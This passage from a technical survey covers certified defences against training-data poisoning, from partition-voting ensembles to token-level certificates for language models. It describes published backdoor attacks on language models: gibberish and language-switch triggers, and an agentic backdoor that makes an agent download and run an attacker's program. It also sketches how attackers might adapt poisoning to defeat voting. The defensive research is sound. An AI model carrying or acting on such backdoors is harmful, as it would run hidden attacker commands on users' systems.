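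Chen and colleagues proposed replacing the random draws with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the contents of an example into a number. To make bags of $k$ examples, the defender uses this number to divide the data into about $n/k$ groups, each of which becomes a bag. If the defender wants more models than that, a second hash function divides the same data differently, and so on. For example, to make three bags of three from six examples, the first hash function supplies two bags and the second supplies one.

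Each example can appear in only one bag per hash function, so inserting or deleting an example changes at most one bag per hash function. Altering an example changes at most two, because the new version may hash to a different bag. The guarantee holds even if an attacker knows the hash function and chooses which bags to target. The defender must also fix all the random choices in training, so that the same bag always produces the same model.

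The table shows the certified accuracy of an ensemble of 100 models, each trained on a bag of 600 images for Fashion-MNIST or 500 for CIFAR-10. Each insertion or deletion counts as one unit of the budget, and each alteration counts as two.

| Dataset and method | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 15 | Budget 20 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, random bags, collective | 77.46% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
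| Fashion-MNIST, hashed bags, individual | 85.54% | 83.16% | 80.49% | 77.97% | 74.86% |
| Fashion-MNIST, hashed bags, collective in batches | 85.95% | 84.07% | 81.52% | 79.17% | 76.39% |
| CIFAR-10, random bags, collective | 23.94% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, hashed bags, individual | 53.96% | 45.71% | 37.87% | 30.08% | 23.15% |
| CIFAR-10, hashed bags, collective in batches | 55.70% | 48.41% | 40.98% | 33.38% | 26.35% |

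Hashing made far more difference than the collective certificate, which added 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points to the hashed results. The CIFAR-10 figures are low given that 25 insertions equal only 0.05% of the training set.

Certified accuracy falls more slowly when the models agree more strongly. On the electricity data, 20 models with hashed bags had an accuracy of 77.39% without an attack and a certified accuracy of 74.58% when the attacker could affect five of them. With the same set-up on a dataset of responses to a bank's telephone marketing, accuracy without an attack was 80.20% and certified accuracy was 38.81%.

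The zeros for random bags are consistent with the results of Jia and colleagues because the certificates assume different attackers. The earlier certificate assumes that the defender draws the bags after the attack, so the attacker can't target the examples that appear most often. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the bags. They rank the earlier certificate below both of their own for random bags, but their figures support this only at small budgets. With 50 random bags on Fashion-MNIST and a budget of 10% of the number of models, the earlier certificate gave a certified accuracy of 65.57%, while both of theirs gave 0%.

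A defender who can keep the random draws secret therefore has some reason to prefer the earlier certificate. However, it applies to an ideal vote over all possible bags and holds only with high probability. The certificates for hashed bags cover the actual models, without statistical error.

### The costs

Training 1,000 networks takes relatively little computation because each one trains on so little data. In the MNIST experiment with bags of 100, one pass over all the bags covers 100,000 images, compared with 60,000 for a single network trained on the full dataset. For CIFAR-10 with bags of 500, it covers 500,000 images instead of 50,000. The defender can train the models in parallel, and Jia and colleagues found bagging faster than the two alternatives, which trained every model on the full dataset. At test time, every input has to pass through every model, which adds computation for as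 long as the ensemble is in use.

The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid. Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures imply that, without any attack, their hashed ensemble was about 70% accurate with 50 models and 62.5% accurate with 100. Single networks trained on all 50,000 images can exceed 90%. Voting doesn't make up for the smaller training sets, because models trained on 500 images each tend to misclassify the same test images.

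Adding more models without shrinking the bags doesn't solve the problem either. On the bank and electricity data, 40 models with hashed bags gave roughly the same certified accuracy as 20, because the bags overlapped and each inserted example could reach two models instead of one. Chen and colleagues found in tests on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 that certified robustness was highest when the number of models times the bag size equalled the size of the training set. In that case, one hash function is enough and no two bags share an example.

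## Voting over separate partitions of the training data

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed training each base model on a separate partition of the data. The vote count alone then gives a certificate for each prediction. Chen and colleagues' work on hashed bags followed two years later.

### The method and its certificate

Deep Partition Aggregation has three steps:

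1. Use a hash function to turn each training example into a number, divide that number by the number of partitions $k$, and let the remainder decide the partition. For images, Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values.
2. Train one base model on each partition. Sort the examples and fix the random seed beforehand, so that the same partition always produces the same model.
3. Give the test input to every model and count the votes. A tie goes to whichever class comes first in a fixed list.

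The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples to partitions in order of arrival, one extra example at the start would move all the later ones to different partitions and could change every model.

To derive the certificate, let $A$ be the winning class with $n_A$ votes and $B$ a rival with $n_B$. An attacker who makes $r$ insertions or deletions can alter at most $r$ partitions. In the worst case, all $r$ of the affected models voted for $A$ before and vote for $B$ afterwards. $A$ loses $r$ votes and $B$ gains $r$, so the gap shrinks by $2r$. The prediction is therefore safe for any $r$ up to

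$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_A - \max_{B \neq A}(n_B + t_B)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t_B$ is 1 if a tie between the two classes would go to $B$ and 0 if it would go to $A$. This is half the vote gap, rounded down, with one vote taken off the gap if the winner would lose a tie.

Suppose 50 models cast 30 votes for "cat", 14 for "dog" and 6 for "fox". The gap between the top two is 16, so eight changed votes could produce a tie at 22. If "cat" comes before "dog" in the list, "cat" wins the tie and the certificate is 8. If "dog" comes first, "dog" wins the tie, and the formula gives $(30 - 15)/2 = 7.5$, which rounds down to a certificate of 7.

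These numbers are counts of insertions and deletions. As with hashed bags, an altered image counts as two changes because the new version may land in a different partition, so a certificate of 8 covers only four altered images. Flipping a label doesn't change the pixels, so if the hash ignores labels, the example stays in its partition and the flip affects only one model. A flip still counts as two changes under Levine and Feizi's general certificate, but as one in a separate version of the defence designed for attackers who can only flip labels.

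Using separate partitions is only slightly less robust than using random bags. Levine and Feizi considered an example with 60,000 labels, 50 for each model, and an attacker who flips 200 of them. The flips would affect 15.4% of random bags and at most 16.7% of partitions. A real random ensemble must also allow for sampling error, which partitions and hashed bags avoid.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) compares published results for partitioning and random bagging on CIFAR-10. Against 10 poisoned examples, partitioning certified more than 46% of test images and random bagging less than 40%. Against 20, the figures were about 34% and less than 25%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to random bagging, because its certificates cover a more general attacker.

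### Certified results and lost accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German road signs in 43 classes. The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Partitions | Images per partition | Accuracy of a base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
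| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

On MNIST, voting makes up for very weak models. A network trained on only 20 digits misclassifies half of the test images, but the networks make different mistakes, and a vote among 3,000 of them is right 93% of the time. The median certificate is 509 images, or 0.85% of the training set. Voting works much less well on CIFAR-10. The best median certificate there is 9 images out of 50,000, or 0.018%, and the ensemble that achieves it misclassifies 30% of unaltered test images. With 1,000 partitions, the vote is right less than half the time even without an attack, so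 there is no median certificate.

More partitions can still help against larger attacks. A certificate cannot cover more changes than half the number of partitions, so 50 partitions certify at most 25 changes. When Wang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment, 50 partitions certified 19.36% of the test images against 20 changes, and 250 partitions certified 34.01%. The defender has to decide in advance how large an attack to prepare for, and preparing for a larger one lowers accuracy even when no attack occurs.

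All these figures come from individual certificates. Wang and colleagues also computed a collective certificate for CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions. It raised certified accuracy against a single insertion or deletion from 67.85% to 68.79%.

### Learning from images without their labels

Base models do badly on small partitions because they see few examples. If the attacker can only flip labels, the images are trustworthy. Every base model can then learn from all the images, as long as it uses only the labels in its own partition. Levine and Feizi call this version Semi-Supervised Deep Partition Aggregation.

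The defender first trains one network on all the images without labels. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, this step used SimCLR, which trains a network to recognise two altered copies of the same image as a pair. The network turns each image into a list of features, and each base model is a linear classifier trained on those features and the labels in its own partition. Because the attacker can't change the images, the defender can sort them and deal them out in turn instead of using a hash. The partitions are then equal in size and don't depend on the labels.

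| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy of a base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate (label flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 83.60% | 95.80% | 176 |

With 50 labels each, the CIFAR-10 models were right 75.83% of the time instead of 23.20%, and going from 50 to 1,000 partitions now lowered the vote's accuracy by less than two percentage points. Because the models nearly always agree, the median certificates for 50 and 250 partitions are at or just below the maximum, which is half the number of partitions. The best earlier certified defence against label flips had a median certificate of 175 on CIFAR-10.

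In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi separated the digits 1 and 7 by sorting the unlabelled images into two clusters by similarity and giving each base model a single label, which served as one vote on which cluster contained the 1s. The resulting classifier was right on 95.5% of test images, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels (45.8%). It was this robust because nearly all of the learning used the unlabelled images, which the attacker could not change.

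### Spreading examples and holding a run-off

Later work kept the basic scheme and tried to get larger certificates from it. In Finite Aggregation, Wang and colleagues let base models share examples again, but in a fixed pattern. The defender splits the data into $kd$ small partitions, assigns each one to $d$ of $kd$ training sets, and trains a model on each set. On average, each model still learns from $1/k$ of the data, and each example still reaches $1/k$ of the models.

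The gain comes from looking at how those particular models vote. The original certificate assumes that every poisoned example takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the rival. Suppose instead that an example reaches four models, of which two vote for the winner, one for the rival and one for some other class. Capturing the first two closes the gap by four votes. Capturing the model that votes for the other class closes it by one, and the model that already votes for the rival has nothing more to give. The total is five votes, where the older reasoning would assume eight. In general, poisoning partition $j$ reduces the winner's lead, as a share of all votes, by at most

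$$\frac{1}{k}\left(1 + v_A^{(j)} - v_B^{(j)}\right)$$

where $v_A^{(j)}$ and $v_B^{(j)}$ are the shares of the $d$ affected models that vote for the winner and the rival. To certify $r$ changes, the defender adds up the $r$ largest of these reductions and checks that the lead is big enough to survive them.

On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, this raised certified accuracy against 10 changes from 46.44% to 50.31% and left ordinary accuracy unchanged at about 70%. But the gain against 20 changes was only about half a percentage point, and the defender has to train 1,600 networks instead of 50. The largest gains on MNIST and GTSRB were 3.05 and 4.77 percentage points.

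*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes how the votes are counted instead. When a model chooses neither of the two leading classes, a majority vote ignores which of them has the higher logit. Run-Off Election picks the top two classes in a first round, then has every model vote for whichever of them has the higher logit. In the earlier example, suppose four of the six "fox" models give "cat" a higher logit than "dog". The second round ends 34 to 16, and the attacker has to close a gap of 18 votes instead of 16.

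The certificate is harder to derive because the attacker has new ways to change the prediction. They can eliminate the winner in the first round by lifting two other classes above it. They can also lift a weak class past the runner-up, if that class would do better against the winner in the run-off. Rezaei and colleagues bound the number of poisoned samples each route needs and certify against the route that needs the fewest. The run-off can also lower a certificate if most of the models that voted for neither finalist prefer the runner-up, and it sometimes slightly reduces ordinary accuracy.

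The run-off raised the certified accuracy of Finite Aggregation by up to 4.79 percentage points on MNIST, 4.73 on CIFAR-10 and 3.54 on GTSRB. It needs far less training than Finite Aggregation when used with the original partitions instead. With 250 partitions of CIFAR-10, training took about 3 hours on one graphics card, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with $d = 16$. With 50 partitions, the run-off certified more images against 15 or more changes than Finite Aggregation with $d = 32$ did, using one thirty-second of the training.

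Rezaei and colleagues also report a gain of about 27 points over Finite Aggregation, but it comes from a "boosted" variant that trains several networks on each partition and averages their logits. The run-off itself added at most 3.7 points to that variant on any dataset. The 27-point gain was also found in only one setting, CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions and 32 networks on each, where certified accuracy against 20 changes was 47.61%. With 16 networks on each partition, it was 27.47%. On GTSRB, going from 16 to 32 networks added less than half a point, so the jump on CIFAR-10 is hard to explain by the extra networks alone.

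### Dropping the one-flip assumption

All the certificates so far assume that a single poisoned example is enough to change a base model's vote. This is plausible for a network trained on 20 images of digits, but much less so for one trained on 5,000 photographs. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, April 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation. Its method, EnsembleCert, covers only label flips.

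Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3 and the winner would keep a tie. The attacker has to switch three models to the rival, so the older certificate is 2. If each model in the majority changes its vote only at the 20th flip, the attacker needs 60 flips and the true certificate is 59. Real models differ in how many flips they withstand, and the attacker will look for the combination that needs the fewest. Moving a vote from the winner to the rival closes the gap by two, while moving it to another class closes the gap by one but may take fewer flips. EnsembleCert treats this search as a knapsack problem, in which items are chosen by weight and value, and a computer can solve it quickly at this size.

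The hard part is finding how many label flips each model withstands. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use the known result that infinitely wide networks behave like a simpler kind of model called a kernel method. The score for each class becomes a weighted sum over the training labels, with weights that depend on how the network relates each training image to the test image. For one of the two training losses they used, the weights never depend on the labels. For the other, this holds if regularisation, the penalty on complicated solutions during training, is strong enough. Flipping a label then changes the scores by a known amount. With two classes, the best attack is to flip the most influential labels first, so the method counts how many of these flips it takes to change the prediction. With more classes, it computes a lower bound on the count, which is enough for a valid certificate.

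On CIFAR-10, strongly regularised wide networks had a median certificate of 219 flips with 10 partitions, where the older reasoning could never certify more than 5. The same kind of network reached 173 with 1,000 partitions, so EnsembleCert certified up to 26.5% more flips with a hundredth of the partitions. On MNIST, the median was 356 with 12 partitions and 82 with 1,200.

Even so, 219 is well below the 392 flips that Levine and Feizi had reported for CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions and ordinary linear classifiers. The gap is larger than it looks, because Mohgaonkar and colleagues take the median over correctly classified images only, while Levine and Feizi take it over the whole test set. The 26.5% comes from comparing two ways of dividing the data with the same type of network, so it is not evidence that ten partitions beat the best older result.

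Partitioning may sometimes reduce certified robustness. In several experiments, a single model trained on all the data had a much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same type. One wide network still had some certified CIFAR-10 predictions at around 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels, while an ensemble with 1,000 partitions can't certify more than 500 flips under the older method. The result depends on regularisation. With a weak penalty, the CIFAR-10 models were easy to manipulate, and the median certificate rose almost in proportion to the number of partitions. Partitioning therefore seems to help when the individual models are fragile, but to limit certified robustness when they are already robust.

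The match with kernel methods is exact only for infinitely wide networks and gets closer as a network gets wider, so the certificate is an approximation for a network of ordinary size. The guarantee holds exactly if a defender deploys the kernel method itself. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tried EnsembleCert on small finite models, using a looser bound on the effect of label flips. EnsembleCert still clearly improved on the older certificate, but the calculation was so slow that they tested only a few partitions of CIFAR-10.

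### The lethal dose conjecture

The certificates on CIFAR-10 are small, and there may be a limit on how much any defence could improve them. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes such a limit. It conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input accurately, then no defence that trains on $N$ possibly poisoned examples can tolerate more than $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. For example, if the best possible learner needed 1,000 photographs to classify some CIFAR-10 image accurately, the limit for that image would be about 50 poisoned examples out of 50,000.

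For a given test input and its most likely class, let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some plausible learner predicts that class with at least a chosen probability. The conjecture is that, for every plausible learner and every training set size $N$, an attacker can reduce the learner's probability of predicting that class to that of a random guess by changing, on average, at most a constant times $N/n$ examples. The attacker knows the distribution of clean data and can both insert and remove examples. "Plausible" excludes learners that ignore their training data and happen to give the right answer.

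The argument compares two possible worlds that require different answers on the same input. Let $\delta$ measure how far apart their data distributions are, as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Wang and colleagues proved that a learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ clean examples to tell the worlds apart, and that an attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing a share $\delta$ of the examples on average. As $\delta$ shrinks, the learner therefore needs proportionally more data, and the attacker needs to poison a proportionally smaller share of it.

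The general conjecture is unproved, but Wang and colleagues proved it for three artificial tasks. In the easiest, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match $k$ groups to $k$ labels. In the hardest, the inputs have nothing in common and the learner has to memorise each one. In the third, each class is a round cloud of points scattered randomly around a centre. In all three, the share of poisoned data needed to defeat every learner is inversely proportional to the number of clean examples needed to learn the task. Photographs lie somewhere between the easiest and hardest tasks, which makes the conjecture plausible for them but does not prove it.

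If it is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is already close to the best possible design. A defender can split the training data into $N/n$ partitions of about $n$ examples each, and the certificate is half the winning class's lead, as a fraction of the votes, multiplied by $N/n$. Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election can then improve only the constant factor, but a factor of five or ten would matter a great deal to a defender whose certificate covers nine images.

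The conjecture also suggests that larger gains could come from base models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tried this with AutoAugment, a ready-made set of rules for creating altered copies of training images. On CIFAR-10, the base models reached their former accuracy with half the data, so the defender could use twice as many partitions. The ensemble then withstood about twice as many poisoned examples at similar certified accuracy, and on GTSRB it withstood more than three times as many. The large improvement in Levine and Feizi's label-flip results fits this pattern, since features learned from unlabelled images greatly reduced the number of labels each model needed.

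### Attacks outside the guarantee

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested what happens when an attacker exceeds the certified budget. They used a version of ImageNet with 1,281,167 small training images in 1,000 classes, put a black square in the centre of randomly chosen training images, and changed the labels of those images to a target class. With 16 partitions, no prediction can be certified against more than 8 changes, which is equivalent to four altered images. The table shows how often test images with the black square were classified as the target class.

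| Trigger | Poisoned images | Single network | 16 partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-by-16 square | 32 | 70.27% | 22.51% |
| 16-by-16 square | 64 | 85.22% | 56.71% |
| 16-by-16 square | 128 | 95.04% | 83.50% |
| 16-by-16 square | 384 | 98.27% | 97.25% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 67.36% | 0.35% |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 80.89% | 2.13% |

Partitioning helped well beyond the certified range, but the extent depended on the trigger. Wang and Feizi's explanation is that a network must be trained on a certain number of poisoned images before it learns a trigger, whatever share of the data they make up. Splitting 3,843 poisoned images 16 ways leaves about 240 for each model, and the single network had failed to learn the one-pixel trigger from 384. The large square is easier to learn, and the defence made almost no difference when 384 images (0.03% of the training set) carried it, or about 24 per model.

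These attacks were not adapted to the defence. A majority needs only nine of the 16 models, so an attacker who could steer all the poison into nine partitions would give each of them nearly twice as much as an even spread would. Steering looks feasible when the hash is a plain sum of pixel values, though Wang and Feizi think other researchers have exaggerated how easy it is. They replaced the plain sum with a randomly weighted one, which is much harder to control. The certificate holds with either hash because it already assumes that each change hits the worst possible partition, but it does not cover the extra protection shown in the table.

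The same experiment shows that the method is poorly suited to a task with many classes. The single network was right 52.53% of the time, an ensemble with 3 partitions 35.92%, and one with 16 partitions 18.29%. Wang and Feizi had made the base models narrower to save computation, but this explains little of the loss of accuracy. The ensemble with 4 partitions used networks of standard width and reached 32.06%, while a single network of that width trained on all the data reached 50.72%. The narrower networks were quicker to train. All 16 together took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single, wider network.

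The label-flip certificates, including EnsembleCert's, assume that nobody has tampered with the images used to train the shared feature extractor. If an attacker can add images to that collection, a single one could in principle affect the features that every base model uses, and the number of partitions would no longer limit the damage. Levine and Feizi state this assumption, which is reasonable when a trusted party collects the images and outsiders supply only the labels, but less suitable when the images are gathered from the web. Neither they nor Mohgaonkar and colleagues attacked the extractor, so their results don't show how much poison an attack would need. A defender who can't vouch for the images can use the general method, but with 250 partitions of CIFAR-10 this lowers accuracy from 90.33% to 55.65%.

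Like bagging's guarantee, this one does not cover evasion. The certificate covers a backdoor only if the trigger would not fool an ensemble trained on clean data. Wang and Feizi's one-pixel trigger met that condition. With 32 poisoned images, it sent 0.12% of test images to the target class, about what chance would produce with 1,000 classes. An adversarial example does not meet the condition, because the attacker designs it to fool an unpoisoned model. Training does not make the base models resist such inputs, and an input that fools one is likely to also fool many of the others.

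## Partition voting for text generators and graphs

Deep Partition Aggregation and its successors protect one label at a time, and the training images they split are independent of each other. A language model instead writes a long series of tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which influences the ones that follow. In a graph, such as a set of research papers linked by citations, the training examples are connected, so splitting the data destroys some of the connections.

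### Voting on each token

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts partition voting to text. The defender splits the training data into partitions and fine-tunes a copy of the same language model on each. Every copy then votes for the next token of the answer. The ensemble adds the winning token to the text, and the copies vote again on the longer text.

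Each winning token gets the usual certificate of about half its lead, but only if all the earlier tokens stay the same. An attacker who changes the second token also changes the input from which the models predict the third. The certificate for a passage is therefore the smallest certificate of any token in it. For example, a passage of three tokens with certificates of 9, 8 and 3 has a certificate of 3. Longer passages are more likely to contain a close vote. If each token had an independent 90% chance of withstanding an attack, ten tokens would all withstand it only 35% of the time.

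Ghitu and Wicker call this guarantee stability, meaning that no token changes. It is stricter than most users need, because an answer that opens with "To clean the surface" instead of "You should clean the surface" may be just as safe. They therefore define a second guarantee, validity, that the attacker cannot make the ensemble produce a particular harmful text.

Validity can hold when stability fails. Suppose 11 of 20 models vote for "I", 9 vote for "Sorry" and none vote for "Sure", the first word of a harmful answer. Changing two votes is enough to make "Sorry" win. To make "Sure" win outright, the attacker must change eight votes, taking some from each of the two leading tokens. Targeted Partition Aggregation finds this number by moving votes from the leading token to the target until the leader is level with the second token, then from both until they are level with the third, and so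 on until the target wins.

However, the printed formula wrongly counts votes the target already has as votes the attacker must still win. With 12 votes for "I", 5 for "Sorry" and 3 for "Sure", changing five votes from "I" to "Sure" makes "Sure" win by 8 to 7, but the formula gives a minimum of eight changes. If the software has the same flaw, the published validity results are too high for prompts where the target already had some votes.

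Validity also covers only the exact wording that the defender checks. An attacker who can't make the ensemble write one dangerous sentence may still be able to make it write a paraphrase.

### How much text the certificates cover

Ghitu and Wicker tested three small language models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains pairs of answers labelled with the one people preferred. They split the dataset into 20 partitions and trained a copy of each model on every partition to favour the preferred answers. The table shows the stability results with plain majority voting. The budget counts insertions and deletions, and the certified length is the average number of opening tokens in an answer that cannot change within that budget.

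| Model | First token certified, budget 1 | First token certified, budget 9 | Certified length, budget 1 | Budget 5 | Budget 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.64% | 45.54% | 6.14 | 1.44 | 0.50 |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.30% | 9.60% | 5.75 | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.81% | 22.54% | 6.30 | 2.08 | 0.45 |

A run-off between the top two tokens raised the certified length to about 8 tokens at a budget of one poisoned example and to between 0.8 and 1.3 tokens at a budget of nine. With nine poisoned examples, nearly the whole answer therefore still has no guarantee.

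The validity results cover longer passages. The targets were the dataset's helpful but potentially unsafe answers. On average, the certificates ruled out the first 20 to 25 tokens of these answers at a budget of 1, and 8 or 9 tokens at a budget of 9.

For Gemma2-2B at a budget of 9, a collective certificate over 100 prompts raised the share of prompts with a certified first token from 26.19% to 95.50%. This gain looks too large, since the collective certificate for stability added at most about nine percentage points. In the printed optimisation problem, the attacker can gain only from models that already vote for the harmful token, but according to the accompanying proof, those are the models the attacker can't use. The stability version contains the same reversal, so it may be a misprint. If it is, the size of the gain has no obvious explanation.

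Voting on every token is slow because the models must wait for each other. Instead, each model can write a phrase of several tokens alone, and the ensemble can vote on whole phrases. With five-token phrases, the guarantees were similar and checking validity took about a fifth of the computation. Longer phrases would scatter the votes, since two models seldom choose exactly the same words. Later phrases in an answer were often more robust than earlier ones because the models tended to give the same stock refusals. A high certificate can therefore reflect repetitive answers as much as resistance to poisoning.

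The guarantee is much stronger when the output is short and the training data is plentiful. In another experiment, where language models chose which software tool to call, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples into 500 partitions of 100. For the median test case, an attacker would have to insert or delete at least 249 examples to make the ensemble produce a different valid call, close to the maximum of 250 for 500 models. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker do not report the accuracy of one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much partitioning reduced accuracy.

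### A test with a published attack

Certificates describe the worst case, so Ghitu and Wicker also tested their 20-model ensembles against a real attack from PoisonBench, an earlier collection of poisoning tests for language models. The attack alters about 10% of the preference dataset so that the preferred answers mention a chosen entity whenever the prompt ends with "What do you think?". Attack success is how much more often the poisoned model mentions the entity after this trigger than a clean model does. The table shows how attack success changes from one model to the ensemble at a sampling temperature of 0.25, which makes the models' word choices fairly predictable.

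| Entity | OLMo-1B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 9.08% to 0.00% | 1.33% to 0.29% | 33.6% to 3.72% |
| Trump | 35.7% to 1.49% | 3.57% to 0.96% | 26.8% to 1.41% |
| Starbucks | 24.3% to 1.56% | 4.53% to 0.37% | 8.87% to 0.29% |
| Tesla | 34.2% to 2.75% | 10.9% to 0.52% | 24.1% to 1.63% |

The ensemble also did better in every case at a temperature of 0.8, where the highest remaining success rate was 5.73%.

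The certificates can't explain this, because every partition contained about 10% poisoned data. Voting itself probably accounts for some of the improvement, because even the single models mentioned the entity in only a minority of answers, and a name loses the vote wherever most of the models leave it out.

The members may also have learned the backdoor less well than the single model. Each trained for 250 steps, the first 100 of them a warm-up at a reduced learning rate, while the single model trained for 5,000. This kept the total amount of training equal, but the comparison does not separate the effect of voting from the effect of shorter training. Testing one member alone would have separated them.

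Ghitu and Wicker describe no attack adapted to the ensemble. An attacker who knew about the vote could, for instance, use the same sentence in every poisoned answer, so that the poisoned models would agree on each token. The attacker could also try to place poisoned answers in a bare majority of the partitions. Because the low success rates come from one existing attack, they give little evidence of how well the ensemble would resist an attacker who plans for the vote.

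### 250 poisoned documents

A budget of nine looks especially small beside the results in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

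With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger with a success rate of 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In a separate test with 1,000 examples, the number ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate.

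An ensemble of 20 models cannot certify anything against 250 poisoned documents. Even if all 20 models agree, ten changed votes produce a tie, so the certificate covers at most ten inserted documents. A hash would put about 12 or 13 of the 250 documents in each partition, so every model would train on poisoned data. Certifying against 250 insertions would take at least 500 models in complete agreement, or 1,000 if the attacker altered existing documents instead.

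However, the same finding suggests that partitioning may protect against more poisoning than the guarantee covers. If a model has to see more than 100 poisoned documents to learn the backdoor, 12 or 13 per model should not be enough. The attacker would need over 1,100 documents to corrupt 11 of the 20 models, even if they could choose the partitions, and over 2,000 if the documents were spread evenly. This fits Wang and Feizi's explanation of why splitting the data weakened their image triggers. But these estimates are extrapolations, since Souly and colleagues did not test ensembles, and other backdoors may take fewer examples to learn.

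### The cost of many language models

Splitting the pretraining data, the text that a language model first learns from, would greatly reduce the quality of the models' output. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, 260 billion tokens suit one model with 13 billion parameters, while each of 20 partitions would suit a model with only 650 million. The 20 small models would take less computation to train than the large one, but would produce much worse text. To vote with 20 large models instead, the defender would need 20 times as much data and computation.

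Splitting fine-tuning takes far fewer computing resources, and Ghitu and Wicker do this in all their experiments. They used LoRA, so each partition adds only a small set of parameters to the shared model. Training and deploying the 500 tool-calling models took less than two hours on one graphics card.

The ensemble needs much more computation when people use it. With the 500 models running one after another on the same card, a tool call took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would bring the time back to about 0.3 seconds, but would need far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, because the models can share the computation in the earlier layers, but it also lowered accuracy from 67% to 54% and the median certificate from 249 to 163.

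Splitting only the fine-tuning data leaves every voter with the same pretrained model. If that model has a backdoor, all the voters start with it, and the certificate does not count the poison that caused it. This matters only if backdoors survive later training on clean data.

Souly and colleagues found that between 50 and 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that similar training nearly removed it from a smaller open model. These examples were German questions with English answers, which directly opposed the planted behaviour, but a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose such examples.

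Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran a more realistic test. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program whenever a file path contained the word "anthropic".

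The backdoor survived three stages of clean training. In the largest model, it worked at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller models. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure for the largest model was 10.5%. The largest model still showed some backdoor behaviour when the poison was 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

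Voting might still partly suppress such a backdoor. A model that ran the attacker's program in only 8% of attempts would have about a 93% chance of running it at least once in 32 attempts, but an 8% minority would lose a vote. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, however, and Hu and colleagues did not test an ensemble. A defender who relies on partitioned fine-tuning must therefore trust the pretrained model, just as the label-flip certificates for images require trust in the shared feature extractor.

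### Splitting a graph

In a citation graph, each paper is a node and each citation is an edge. A node has features, such as the words in the paper, and may have a label, such as the paper's topic. A graph neural network predicts the missing labels from each node's features and those of its neighbours. An attacker can add false citations, delete real ones, change labels or alter features.

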